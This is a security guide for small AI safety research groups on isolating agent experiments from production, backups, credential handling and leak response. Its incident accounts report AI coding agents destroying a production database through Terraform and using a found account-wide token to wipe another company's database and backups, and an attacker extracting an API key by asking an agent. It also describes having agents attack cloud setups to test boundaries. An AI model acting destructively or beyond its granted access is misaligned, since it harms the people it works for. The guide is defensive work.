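METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug or seen private data. It considers it highly unlikely that they saw any, because they would have had to find the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing any error messages. This seems a fair reading of the logs, although METR increased its logging of database queries only after the incident.

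The bug let outsiders read the database, and a separate fault, the misfiling of transcripts, had put sensitive material in it. Read-only access helped with neither, because it stops people from changing data but not from reading it.

METR then built a separate environment for its public applications to keep a misconfigured public service from exposing internal data. It has also shut down old, unneeded infrastructure, and a small group can do the same for free by turning off forgotten demos and dashboards. A group that takes a service down in an emergency should write down what to check before restoring it, since METR missed the chance to fix its faulty route while the route was offline.

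### Separate accounts and networks

Alexey Grigorev runs online courses through DataTalks.Club, which is closer in size to a small research group than METR or Meta is. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He added the site to the setup that ran his course platform instead of giving it its own. The agent advised against this, but sharing saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The AI Incident Database includes his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026).

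Grigorev managed his cloud machines with Terraform, a program that creates machines from a written description and records them in a state file. He had changed computers and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing machines and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.

While the agent worked, he copied the old state file across. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the new state file with the old one, then used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it. The old file listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's servers, network and database. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including 1.9 million rows in one table.

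Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. But the mistake did so much damage only because one login controlled both sites. If the new website had been in its own cloud account, a login for that account could not have affected the course platform, whichever list Terraform was using.

AWS makes this separation easy. Creating an account is free, and a login for one account doesn't work in another unless someone grants access. AWS's *Review Test and Production Environments Solution* advises beginners to start with two accounts, one for tests and one for production. The main exception to this separation is the account used for billing and for creating the others, because its administrators can often get into all of them. Groups should not run experiments in that account and should sign in to it as rarely as possible.

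New cloud accounts also start with separate private networks, and the group should leave them unconnected. Office and home networks need more attention. A machine that runs agents can go on the router's guest network, which on most routers separates it from the other devices. Apps that link a team's machines into one private network often let every machine contact all the others by default, so adding a server may let it reach everyone's laptop.

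### No login path from research to production

Someone who takes over a machine, or an agent that misbehaves on it, can use any login stored there. Logins should therefore run from the more trusted machine to the less trusted one. NCSC's *Security Architecture Anti-patterns* uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that is less trusted than the system itself. A researcher does this when they update the group's website from a server full of experimental agents.

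The remedy is to "browse down", which means keeping one clean machine for administration and doing riskier work in a virtual machine on it or on a remote machine it connects to. NCSC explains that malware in the riskier environment is then not "underneath" the clean one. This matters because whoever controls a host machine can control the virtual machines on it. A researcher can therefore reasonably read email on the laptop and run agents in a virtual machine, but reading email in a virtual machine on a computer where agents run freely protects very little.

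SSH agent forwarding (unrelated to AI agents) is an easily overlooked login path. It lets a remote server use the keys on a researcher's laptop while the connection is open. Code with administrator rights on a research server could use those keys to log in to production. The option is off by default, but people often turn it on to download code from a private repository.

Many groups keep their website in a code repository and have a service automatically publish each change within minutes. An agent that can write to that repository can therefore change the website without logging in to it. The website should have its own repository, where a change goes live only after a second person approves it.

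### Moving data without opening a route

Researchers still need to publish results on the website and use old results in new experiments. Copying the data is safer than connecting the two systems. METR's viewer could not have exposed private data if it had run on a server that held only published transcripts and could not connect to the internal database.

For publication, a small group can use a short script that runs on the internal side:

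1. A researcher lists the runs to publish, by number.
2. The script copies only those runs to a new folder. It refuses any run whose model isn't on a list of public models, and it searches the text for codenames and anything that looks like a key.
3. A colleague reads a sample and approves the folder.
4. The script uploads the folder to the public account as ordinary files.

Naming the runs to include is safer than naming those to leave out, because a mislabelled or forgotten run then stays private. The check against a list of public models is meant to catch misfiled transcripts like METR's. It should use the model name in the run's log, since someone may have put the run in the wrong folder. The colleague's approval matters because the group can't reliably take anything back once outsiders have downloaded it.

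A website made of ordinary files also has no database for an attacker to query. Visitors can't run searches on the server, but they can download the whole published set and search it themselves. The Run layer of AISI's Engineering Playbook also covers how to deploy an application, which is more than a group of three needs if its website consists of plain pages.

Research that uses production data should work from a read-only copy. For example, an agent analysing last year's results should use a copy made the night before and kept in the research account, so that a bad command can damage only the copy. New runs can write their logs to a folder in the research account, and a program on the production side can collect them. The research machines then never need a login for the main database. The copy should leave out anything the experiment doesn't need, since whoever controls the agent can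 read everything in it.

### Backups that research credentials can't delete

The request that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded to faster support to get help that night, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was working on the company's staging environment, a copy of production for trying out changes, but it had found an access token on the user's machine that worked for the whole account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data. Railway's dashboard already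 held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Both owners got their data back because the provider could recover it. A group shouldn't count on this, but it can keep its own recoverable backups. The *AWS Platform Guide* by thoughtbot, a software consultancy, puts backups in a separate account and restricts access so that an attacker in another account can't delete them. Production may add new copies to the backup account but may not remove old ones, and research logins don't work there. AWS can also lock a stored file so that even an administrator can't delete it before a set date.

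A long lock on backups can conflict with a promise to a company that has lent the group a model. If the group has agreed to delete the transcripts within two weeks, it shouldn't put them in a backup that it can't erase for a month.

While he waited for AWS, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and moved the state file from his computer to shared storage. He notes that deletion protection can still be switched off from the command line, so it mainly guards against accidents. An agent with administrator rights might switch it off to finish its task. Grigorev also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The agent now proposes a plan, and he reads it and types the commands himself. This is slower, but the delay will hardly matter to a small group because it rarely changes its production systems.

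### What three people can do in a day

It is usually easier to move research than production, because experiments are temporary, while the website and database have users, old settings and links that nobody remembers. The group can leave production where it is, open a new account for research and start every new experiment there. The times below are rough estimates for people who already know their cloud provider.

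| Measure | Time | On the first day? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cloud account for research, with its own spending alert | 1 to 2 hours | Yes |
| A spare laptop or rented server for agents, with its own accounts | 1 hour | Yes |
| Nightly backups in a third account, plus a monthly copy on a disk that stays unplugged | 2 hours | Yes |
| Read-only copies of old results for research | 1 hour | Yes |
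| A first restore test | 1 to 2 hours | Yes |
| Published results as plain files | 1 hour for a simple site, a week for an interactive viewer | Perhaps |
| Moving existing production systems to a clean account | Several days | No |
| Having an agent try to cross the boundary | 2 days or more | No |

Two people can do the five "yes" items in parallel while the third continues research. If they have only an hour, they should start with the backups, because backups help after nearly every kind of accident, including those unrelated to agents.

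The agents' machine needs its own accounts as well as its own hardware, or the group repeats Yue's arrangement. An agent that has to send email should get a new address with nothing in it. The group also needs to be able to stop the machine from anywhere. A cloud provider's phone app can usually switch off a rented server. A Mac mini in another room is harder to stop, but a smart plug that cuts its power would work.

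OpenClaw's administration page should accept connections only from the group's own machines, so that strangers can't use remote control to get in. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many people expose the page to the internet, and cites a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, that outsiders can read a badly configured agent's settings through it.

### Trying to cross the boundary

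A diagram with two separate accounts shows only what the group intended. To find out whether the separation exists, somebody has to sit at a research machine and try to get into production. A few simple attempts take about an hour:

| Attempt | From | Result if the separation holds |
|---|---|---|
| List the production account's machines and files | Research login | Access denied |
| Connect to the production database and the office laptops | Research server | No connection |
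| Publish a harmless change to the website | Research login | Refused, or held for approval |
| Delete a dummy backup made for this test | Research and production logins | Refused |
| Read an unpublished transcript | Public web server | No connection and no stored login |

The person should use the dummy backup and never a real one, because the deletion might succeed. A list like this also covers only the routes the group has thought of.

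AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a more thorough attempt. Over two weeks, the institute's engineers and security staff had several leading models look for weaknesses in the cloud platform where its researchers work. They tested a staging version that was entirely independent of production and held no real data, but had the same defences. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access, since a misbehaving agent would start from much the same position. The goal was to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

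The staff tried three methods of finding security flaws in the platform. In one, a coding agent read the platform's source code. In another, an agent attacked the staging platform by itself, in an Inspect evaluation the staff had built. In the third, a security researcher worked alongside a model and approved each action before it ran. The source code method took the least effort to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of those flaws turned out to be harmless or fixed elsewhere in the code, and sorting the reports took more of the staff's time than either of the other methods.

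Both methods that attacked the running platform found a way for an ordinary user to access other users' work and data without any action by those users. The attack chained five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole chain for less than £150 in model fees, and the entire project cost under £1,000 in fees. AISI has fixed the flaw.

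AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected traffic. A small group probably has a basic system or none, so an absence of alerts during its own test would be no evidence that the separation held.

AISI is a well-funded government institute, and the low fees don't include two weeks of skilled work. But its platform is far more complicated than two or three cloud accounts, so a group of three could probably run a useful version of the test in two days. The group would build a copy of its setup with dummy data, put a marker file on the copy's production side, give an agent a research login and ask it to read the file. If the agent returns the file's contents, a route exists, and nobody has to judge whether a report is serious. A failed attempt is much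 weaker evidence that there is no route, since another model or a larger budget might succeed.

The copy has to match the original, including its flaws. This is fairly easy for AISI because it creates its platform from code. A group that configured everything through web pages could miss an important setting when making the copy, and would learn more from the test by first defining its setup in a tool like Terraform. The agent in this test deliberately attacks systems, so it needs a closed network and an explicit list of permitted targets. The group should also read its cloud provider's rules on security testing before it starts.

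### A restore test with times

Grigorev admits he had never fully tested restoring his backups. He now has a program that restores one every night. AWS makes a backup at about 2 a.m., and an hour later the program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The program then runs a query that counts the rows in one table. If the query works, the program stops the new database, keeps it as a spare and deletes the previous night's.

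The count confirms that the database opens, but an old or half-empty copy could pass as well. A person should therefore do a fuller test every few months, ideally someone who did not set up the backups. For a small results database, the morning might go like this:

| Time | Step | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Find the written instructions and sign in to the backup account | Nobody has to ask the colleague who wrote them |
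| 10:15 | Start restoring last night's backup to a new, empty database | The live database is untouched |
| 10:45 | Compare the row counts with the live database and look up the newest result | The counts nearly match and the newest result is from yesterday |
| 11:00 | Recalculate one published figure from the restored data | It matches the website |
| 11:15 | Open five old transcripts at random | All of them are complete |
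| 11:30 | Write down the time taken and delete the restored copy | The next person knows what to expect |

The restored database must not connect to anything live. Otherwise a scheduled job might start on it and send people duplicate emails, or write test data back to production.

The test shows how long recovery takes, here about an hour and a quarter including checking the data, and how much work a failure could destroy. If backups run at 2 a.m. and the database disappears at 11 p.m., as Grigorev's did, the group loses up to 21 hours of results. Most groups can accept that loss if the raw logs are stored elsewhere and someone can reload them. Hourly backups make sense during a month with a borrowed model that nobody can run again afterwards.

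## Issuing, storing and revoking credentials

Separate accounts no longer keep research away from production once someone leaves a production login on a research machine. This happens easily because a key is a single line of text that people paste into scripts, chat messages and rented servers. For each credential, a group has to decide who may ask for it, who issues it, where it is kept, how programs use it and when it stops working. METR had trouble at most of these stages in March 2026.

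### How METR lost a key

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, but the machine held an API key for the account METR uses for public models. The researcher had deliberately put the machine on the public internet, with a Google login to control access to its app. METR describes the app as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote most of it. The login check failed open, silently turning authentication off, and anyone could use the app for several days.

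METR suspects the attacker was looking through lists of newly registered websites. When a website gets a certificate for encrypted connections, its name appears in public logs, which anyone can search for words that suggest AI agents. So a new site is easy to find even if its owner has told nobody the address.

The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added their own SSH key so they could return to the machine later. Over the next three weeks, they used the stolen API key to consume about $600,000 in credits.

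METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice:

- Its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge for models. Its tests of unreleased models also produce many spurious errors about usage limits, so staff had learned to ignore them.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits.
- The model's developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and at the time METR could not put a spending limit on that kind of key.

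A small group is less likely to have the first problem, because heavy use stands out in an account that normally spends $50 a day. The third problem could affect any group with donated credits.

Once METR realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, it traced the source to the researcher's machine. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its disk and replaced every credential on it. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and told the AI company. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings, looked for further damage and found nothing beyond the one stolen key.

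METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and introduced a security review for any app researchers want to make public. It also added spending alerts where it could and reduced false alarms. A group of five can replace most of the review by keeping research apps on a private network by default, so that nobody outside the group can open them. If an app has to be public, someone who didn't build it should check that it refuses access from a browser that isn't logged in, and that it still does so when the login service is blocked.

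### Requesting and issuing a key

A request can be a short message to the account's administrator. It should name the person, the project, the models, the machine that will hold the key, a budget and an end date. The administrator creates the key and records these details, but not the key itself, in the group's spreadsheet. This takes about five minutes and gives someone a chance to question a request to put the key on a personal machine.

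Each person should have a separate key for each project, which means only twelve keys for six people with two projects each. If all six share one key and its usage jumps, they have to ask one another who is running what, and anyone who has stolen it could keep spending in the meantime. With separate keys, the provider's usage page shows which key is responsible. The group can also revoke that key without stopping anyone else's work, so people are less reluctant to revoke it on suspicion alone.

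The key should give access to as little as possible. A key for testing one public model doesn't need access to other models, the account's stored files or the settings page. Many providers let an administrator set these limits when creating the key.

The administrator should share the key through a shared folder in a password manager rather than in a chat message. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that about 28% of the leaks it handles are entirely outside code repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira. People tend to paste credentials there when something has broken and a colleague needs access fast. The message then stays searchable for years, and any agent that can read the group's chat can find it.

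### What a spending limit would have saved

METR's thief spent $600,000 in about 21 days, an average of $28,571 a day or roughly $1,190 an hour. Suppose the key had had a daily cap of $1,000 and an alert at the same amount. At the average rate, the thief would have reached the cap in about 50 minutes. The total loss would then have depended on how quickly somebody responded:

| Arrangement | Loss | Saving |
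|---|---|---|
| No cap and no alert, as happened | $600,000 | None |
| Daily cap, but nobody reads the alert for three weeks | $21,000 | $579,000 |
| Alert only, and somebody revokes the key 12 hours later | About $15,300 | About $584,700 |
| Daily cap and alert, with the same 12-hour delay | $1,000, or $2,000 if the delay includes midnight | At least $598,000 |

The 12-hour delay is realistic for an alert that arrives at night, and METR escalates some alerts after they go unresolved for that long. The figures are rough because the real thief probably didn't spend at a steady rate. Still, an alert answered by the next morning would have saved slightly more money than a cap that nobody watched.

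Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that a team of three developers in Mexico usually paid Google about $180 a month. In February 2026, somebody used their key to run up roughly $82,000 in two days. The story comes from a Reddit post by one developer, who said that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. At $41,000 a day, a group that checks its spending once a week could go bankrupt before it noticed the charges.

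Not all providers offer daily caps. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly limits, which an administrator can set for the whole organisation or for a single project. OpenAI refuses further requests when spending reaches a hard limit, but because of a short lag the total can end up slightly over. Alerts send a notification without blocking requests.

Monthly limits can work well for small groups if each experiment has its own project, with a limit equal to its whole budget. For example, if three trial runs cost $1.80 in total, 200 runs should cost about $120, and a limit of $200 leaves room for unexpected costs. A thief could take at most $200 a month, plus a little more before the limit takes effect. However, a theft that used up the limit would stop the experiment until somebody raised it.

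A group should also test whether its spending limit stops requests. When OpenAI introduced project limits in May 2024, Willison welcomed them because, according to the settings page, OpenAI would reject requests above the limit. A user later complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Project limits not being respected*, that support staff had confirmed the limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI's current documentation again describes limits that stop requests. The administrator can set a limit of a few dollars on an empty project and run a cheap model past that limit to see whether requests fail.

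### When a key has no limit

METR could not cap its donated key, and other groups with free credits may have the same problem. They have several options:

- **Ask the donor for smaller portions.** The company could grant the credits month by month, or lower the number of requests the key can make per minute. If the lower rate allowed at most $50 of use an hour, a thief could take $25,200 in three weeks.
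- **Put the key on a relay.** A small server holds the key and forwards everyone's requests. It counts the tokens at the public price and refuses requests above a daily total. Researchers get a password for the relay and never see the key.
- **Look at the usage every day.** A script can post yesterday's usage in dollars to the group's chat, where each researcher confirms their share. Pricing the tokens is important because a free account shows a bill of zero however much a thief uses.
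- **Save the free credits for planned evaluations.** For casual experiments, a paid key with a $50 limit is safer.

The relay is the best of these because it gives the group a limit that the provider doesn't offer. A group that can't set one up right away can still do the daily check and keep the uncapped key off any machine that accepts connections from the internet.

### Signing in

People's own logins matter more than most API keys, since an attacker who gets into an administrator's account can create new keys. The best arrangement for a small group is central sign-in, where each person uses one account, usually with Google or Microsoft, to log in to other services. The group can then enforce strong sign-in in one place and remove a departing member's access to most services by disabling one account. Some services offer central sign-in only on expensive plans. The group should keep a list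 of these so that it remembers to close those accounts when somebody leaves.

A password and a six-digit code from a phone are no longer enough to secure an account. Third Bit recommends authenticator apps over text messages because attackers can intercept texts. *Slopportunity knocks* (Shonaldmann, 2026), a guide for startups by the security firm Latacora, argues that fake login pages now collect both kinds of code. The victim types the code into the fake page, and the attacker uses it on the real one within seconds.

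Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent phishing through fake login pages. The device holds a secret that never leaves it during a login, and uses it to sign a challenge from the website. The signature is valid only for that website's address. A fake page has a different address, so it can't get a signature that works on the real site, even if the user is fooled.

Shonaldmann considers hardware keys the strongest option because passkeys that sync between devices could leak while syncing. A malicious agent could also, in theory, copy a passkey from an unlocked password manager, but not from a hardware key. Either option is a big improvement on codes, so adopting one promptly is better than delaying to debate the choice. Hardware keys typically cost $30 to $60 each, and each person needs two in case one gets lost, so a group of six would pay $360 to $720.

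Passkeys and hardware keys both use FIDO2, the standard METR requires for its logins. METR also has separate accounts for administration, enrolled in Google's stricter protection programme. A small group can copy this by giving two people a second account that they use only to change settings and sign out of afterwards. While someone is signed in, their browser stores a session cookie, a token that keeps them signed in, which malware can steal without needing the password or hardware key. Signing out of the administrator's account leaves no useful cookie to steal.

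None of this would have saved METR's key. The app offered a Google login, but the fault let visitors in without using it.

### Storing a key

Programmers often keep keys in a file called ".env" in the same folder as their code, because many tutorials do it that way. Any program the researcher runs, including an agent, can usually read that file. Shonaldmann warns that the software around coding agents often lets them read the entire file system, even in a "sandbox mode".

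A secrets manager is a better place for keys than the script itself. It encrypts the keys and releases them to approved people and programs. For six people, a shared password manager with a command-line tool is enough. The script contains only a reference, such as "the OpenAI key in the test-cheating vault", and the tool fetches the key when the script starts. A researcher can then publish or copy the folder without including the key.

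However, the running script still has the key in its memory, and often in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Third Bit considers environment variables acceptable for storage. They keep keys out of the code, but malware collects environment variables too, as the LiteLLM case below shows. It is best to fetch a key just before the run, give it only to the program that needs it, and have the password manager ask for a fingerprint each time.

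Nobody is there to touch a fingerprint reader when an experiment runs overnight on a rented server. The server can instead have its own login to the secrets manager, with access only to that project's vault and an expiry time of the next morning. An attacker who takes over the server then gets only that project's keys.

Keys also tend to get copied to several places. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and stole credentials from developers' machines. It found 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, an average of about nine copies per secret. Deleting the ".env" file is therefore unlikely to remove every copy. A group that moves to a secrets manager should issue new keys and revoke the old ones instead of copying them across.

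### Keys in public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. GitGuardian profits from alarm about leaks, and its total includes secrets that it could not test. But when it retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

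That finding seems the most important, because an owner can revoke a key in a few minutes. GitGuardian says teams leave keys active because they are afraid of breaking something that depends on them. Using a separate key for each project reduces this fear, since the administrator knows what will stop working when a key is revoked.

Coding assistants may make credential leaks more common. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public code changes that people made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The assistant may not have caused the difference, since its users may be less experienced or connect to more services. GitGuardian stresses that a person still decides what to publish.

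Research groups face an additional risk because they often work in a private repository and make it public with the paper. According to GitGuardian, 32.2% of private repositories contain at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A repository also keeps its history, so a key deleted a year ago is still there. It is safer to run a free secret scanner on the final code and then copy it into a new repository without the history. The scan should also cover published transcripts, because an agent may have printed its settings during a run.

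### Theft through a software package

A researcher can follow all these rules and still expose every key on a machine by installing a routine update. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for calling many companies' models through one interface. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they got a token for publishing LiteLLM by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

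The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched each machine for SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and environment variables. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled the project's own. Attackers can use stolen publishing tokens to infect further packages.

People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI got the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and blocked the versions about an hour and a quarter later, for a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the total at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into stages. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check.

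PyPI also estimates the share of users who accept whatever version is newest. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are about 46% of that. Most of the other users had fixed the version in advance, so they did not download the malicious code.

Two measures give a small group most of this protection. A **lock file** records the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents, and the installer accepts only packages that match. The command "pip freeze" does not produce a lock file because it omits the fingerprints. A **cooldown** makes the installer ignore versions released within, say, the last three days, since malware is usually found within that time. In uv, a popular Python package installer, this takes one line in a settings file. Shonaldmann believes that a cooldown of two or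 three days would have stopped most of the package attacks that Latacora has dealt with. The cooldown should apply to the whole machine, since agents often install packages outside any project.

A cooldown also delays security fixes, so a researcher has to override it when a fix is urgent. The researcher should read the project's security notice first and limit the override to one named version.

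LiteLLM's developers responded in March by pausing releases and rebuilding the system that publishes them. According to LiteLLM, attackers got in again on 21 October, and that system built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The genuine signature showed only where the software came from. Users of the project's official Docker image had been safe in March because it used fixed versions, but the October version was also published as a Docker image, which a cooldown in a Python installer doesn't cover. A group that names its images by digest, as AISI advises, would not have received the malicious image automatically.

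No setting catches every malicious package, so groups should also install and update research software on machines or in containers that hold no valuable keys for a package to find. Willison recounts that Callum McMahon, the engineer who reported the March attack, confirmed it using a fresh download in an isolated container.

### Letting an agent use a service without the key

An agent can't reveal a key that it doesn't have. The relay from the internet experiments, which kept the model's key outside the sandbox, also works for other services. Anthropic recommends the arrangement in its documentation on secure deployment, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version for coding agents on a laptop. It works as follows:

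1. The real key is in the laptop's password store, outside the sandbox. Inside, the agent's settings contain a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed".
2. The agent sends a request to the service in the normal way, with the placeholder where the key should be.
3. The proxy intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is on the allowlist.
4. If it is, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, forwards the request and can record it in a log.
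5. The proxy passes the answer back to the agent.

An attacker who asked this agent for its key, as METR's attacker did, would get the placeholder, and so would a malicious package inside the sandbox. The agent also can't publish the key by accident or save it for a later run. For some keys, Docker's proxy also checks the service's responses, because an error message can repeat the key. Docker warns that this check can miss a key the service has altered, for example by splitting it in two.

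The proxy does not stop the agent from misusing the service. An agent with access to a model can still spend money on it, and an agent with access to GitHub can still upload a secret file. If the key allows deleting a database, the agent can delete it through the proxy. The group therefore still needs keys with narrow permissions and a spending limit. Where possible, the proxy should also check each request and, for example, refuse anything except reading.

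The proxy also has to be out of the attacker's reach. METR's attacker got lasting access to the machine. If a proxy had been running there under the same user account, the attacker could probably have read the key from it. If a server accepts visitors, the proxy should run on a different machine.

Most small groups can use an existing proxy:

- **Inspect experiments.** For agents that run inside a sandbox, AISI's *Agent Bridge* keeps the model's key on the host and serves only the models that the researcher has chosen. It normally blocks web search through the provider, but most of the ready-made coding agents for Inspect switch that on, so researchers have to check.
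- **Coding agents on a laptop.** Docker's sandboxes include the proxy. They also turn on SSH agent forwarding by default, so the group should switch it off.
- **Rented sandboxes.** Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* explains how to put the key in a separate container next to the sandbox.

Docker keeps its keys in the operating system's encrypted store if there is one. Many rented Linux servers don't have one, so Docker prints a notice and saves the keys in an ordinary file protected only by file permissions.

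Proxies can have security flaws too. LiteLLM can also run as a proxy for a whole team, and the LiteLLM project has reported several flaws in 2026. One, in the code that checks users' keys, let an attacker inject database commands. Another could, in certain set-ups, let strangers open the administration pages without logging in. A third caused keys to be written to the logs. A proxy that holds all of a group's keys is an attractive target, so it should accept connections only from the group's own machines and get security fixes immediately. A group that uses a single provider should prefer a simpler proxy, because fewer features mean fewer possible flaws.

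Some work requires some secrets in the sandbox. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes how GitHub keeps model tokens in a separate proxy, says that keeping secrets out of the sandbox trades off against usefulness, because coding agents need broad access to tools and files. When a program needs a real key, the group can create one just for that run, with a budget of a few dollars, and revoke it afterwards.

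### Expiry and replacement

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. If METR's key had expired after 12 hours, the thief would have spent about $14,300 at the average rate. But the thief also had access to the machine, so they could have taken the next token too. Expiry works best against thieves who have only a copy of the token, such as those behind the LiteLLM malware. It helps less than it used to because, according to Shonaldmann, attackers who once sold stolen credentials now often use them almost immediately.

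Each time a researcher signs in, a cloud provider can issue a token that lasts a few hours. These tokens should replace permanent cloud keys on laptops. Groups that publish their own Python packages can use PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which creates a short-lived token for each release, so nobody has to store a permanent one. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack.

Many model providers still issue keys that never expire. The administrator can put the project's end date in a calendar and revoke such a key that day. Three months is a reasonable maximum lifetime for a key. A computer generates API keys at random, so this limit isn't open to Third Bit's objection to compulsory 90-day password changes. Third Bit calls those changes "security theater" because they make people choose worse passwords.

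To replace a key routinely, the administrator creates a new one, switches the program to it, waits a day to see whether anything still uses the old key, and then revokes the old key. Practising this once with an unimportant key helps prepare for an emergency, when there is no time to wait.

### When somebody leaves

The group should remove a leaver's access on the same day, however friendly the departure. Otherwise it will forget, and nobody will be watching the old accounts. A group of six has few accounts and usually knows the date in advance, so it can finish the job in an hour:

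1. Before the last day, ask which scheduled jobs run under the person's account, and move them. Make sure that they aren't the only administrator of anything.
2. Disable their central account and end its open sessions, because a browser that is already signed in may otherwise stay signed in.
3. Revoke the API keys listed under their name in the spreadsheet. Disabling the central account usually leaves these working.
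4. Remove their SSH keys from every server.
5. Go through the services that don't use central sign-in, and change any password that the group still shares.
6. Try one of the old keys, and check that the service refuses it.

Interns, contractors and collaborators on a single paper need the same treatment. The group should set an end date when it creates their accounts, because there may be no last day in the office to remind anyone to close them.

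### The first hour after a suspected leak

If a researcher in the six-person group notices that a key has run up $400 in charges overnight with no experiment running, the group should treat it as a theft, even though the cause might be a forgotten script. Responding to a false alarm would interrupt an experiment, but a theft could cost thousands of dollars an hour. Third Bit advises replacing credentials before anyone understands the full extent of the problem.

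| Minutes | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Revoke the key from a device that has had no contact with the affected machine | This stops the spending, and malware on the affected machine can't see the login |
| 5 to 10 | Phone a colleague and start a list of actions with times | One person can act while the other checks and writes |
| 10 to 20 | Cut the affected machine off from the network and copy its disk, without deleting anything | The thief may have left a way back in, and the copy is evidence |
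| 20 to 40 | Revoke every other credential on that machine, starting with email, central sign-in and the cloud administrator's login | Those accounts can reset or create the others |
| 40 to 50 | Check the accounts for new users, API keys, SSH keys and machines, and find the first unusual request | A thief may have created a second way in before losing the first |
| 50 to 60 | Tell the provider, and any company whose model or data was within reach | They can block the thief, search their own logs and perhaps cancel the charges |

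If somebody else may be using a key, the researcher should revoke it before creating a replacement, even if this breaks something. For a planned change, the replacement should come first so that nothing breaks. If the key was in public code, the researcher should revoke it before cleaning up the repository, because others may already have copies.

Groups are most likely to cut the fourth step short. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that any machine that installed the malicious LiteLLM versions exposed all its credentials, and checking it for anything the attackers left running. Removing the package doesn't secure keys that were already exposed. The spreadsheet shows which keys should be on the machine, but the group also has to search the disk copy for others, such as a key somebody pasted in for a test.

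The group should issue new keys only from a clean machine, with a spending limit on each. It should keep the affected machine off until somebody knows how the attacker got in, then build a new machine instead of repairing the old one. If METR had revoked only the API key and put a new key on the same machine, the attacker's SSH key would still have worked.

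## Why people take shortcuts, and what reduces them

The researcher who exposed METR's key had put a login page in front of the app. Grigorev let a new website share a setup with his course platform after his agent advised against it. Both knew something about the risk, so a lecture on security probably wouldn't have helped them much. Research on ordinary offices suggests that people often skip a precaution because it gets in the way of the work they are paid to do.

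### Rules that clash with the work

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) blamed weak passwords on security rules, while security departments at the time tended to blame careless staff. The study collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. One employee wrote down their password because they had to choose a new one every month. The technology company also required individual passwords for teamwork, which staff thought made no sense. People who had to get around one rule lost respect for the others, and security got steadily worse.

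Half of the respondents admitted to writing passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the real share could be much higher. At the construction company, by contrast, threats were obvious and staff took exemplary care of their own passwords.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All knew that their information was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. When the official procedure was too slow or impossible to follow, security-conscious staff devised their own procedures, which the paper calls shadow security. The interviewees had volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have been more conscientious than their colleagues. In a small AI safety group, a researcher might similarly keep keys in a personal password manager because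 the only person who can grant access to the shared one is asleep.

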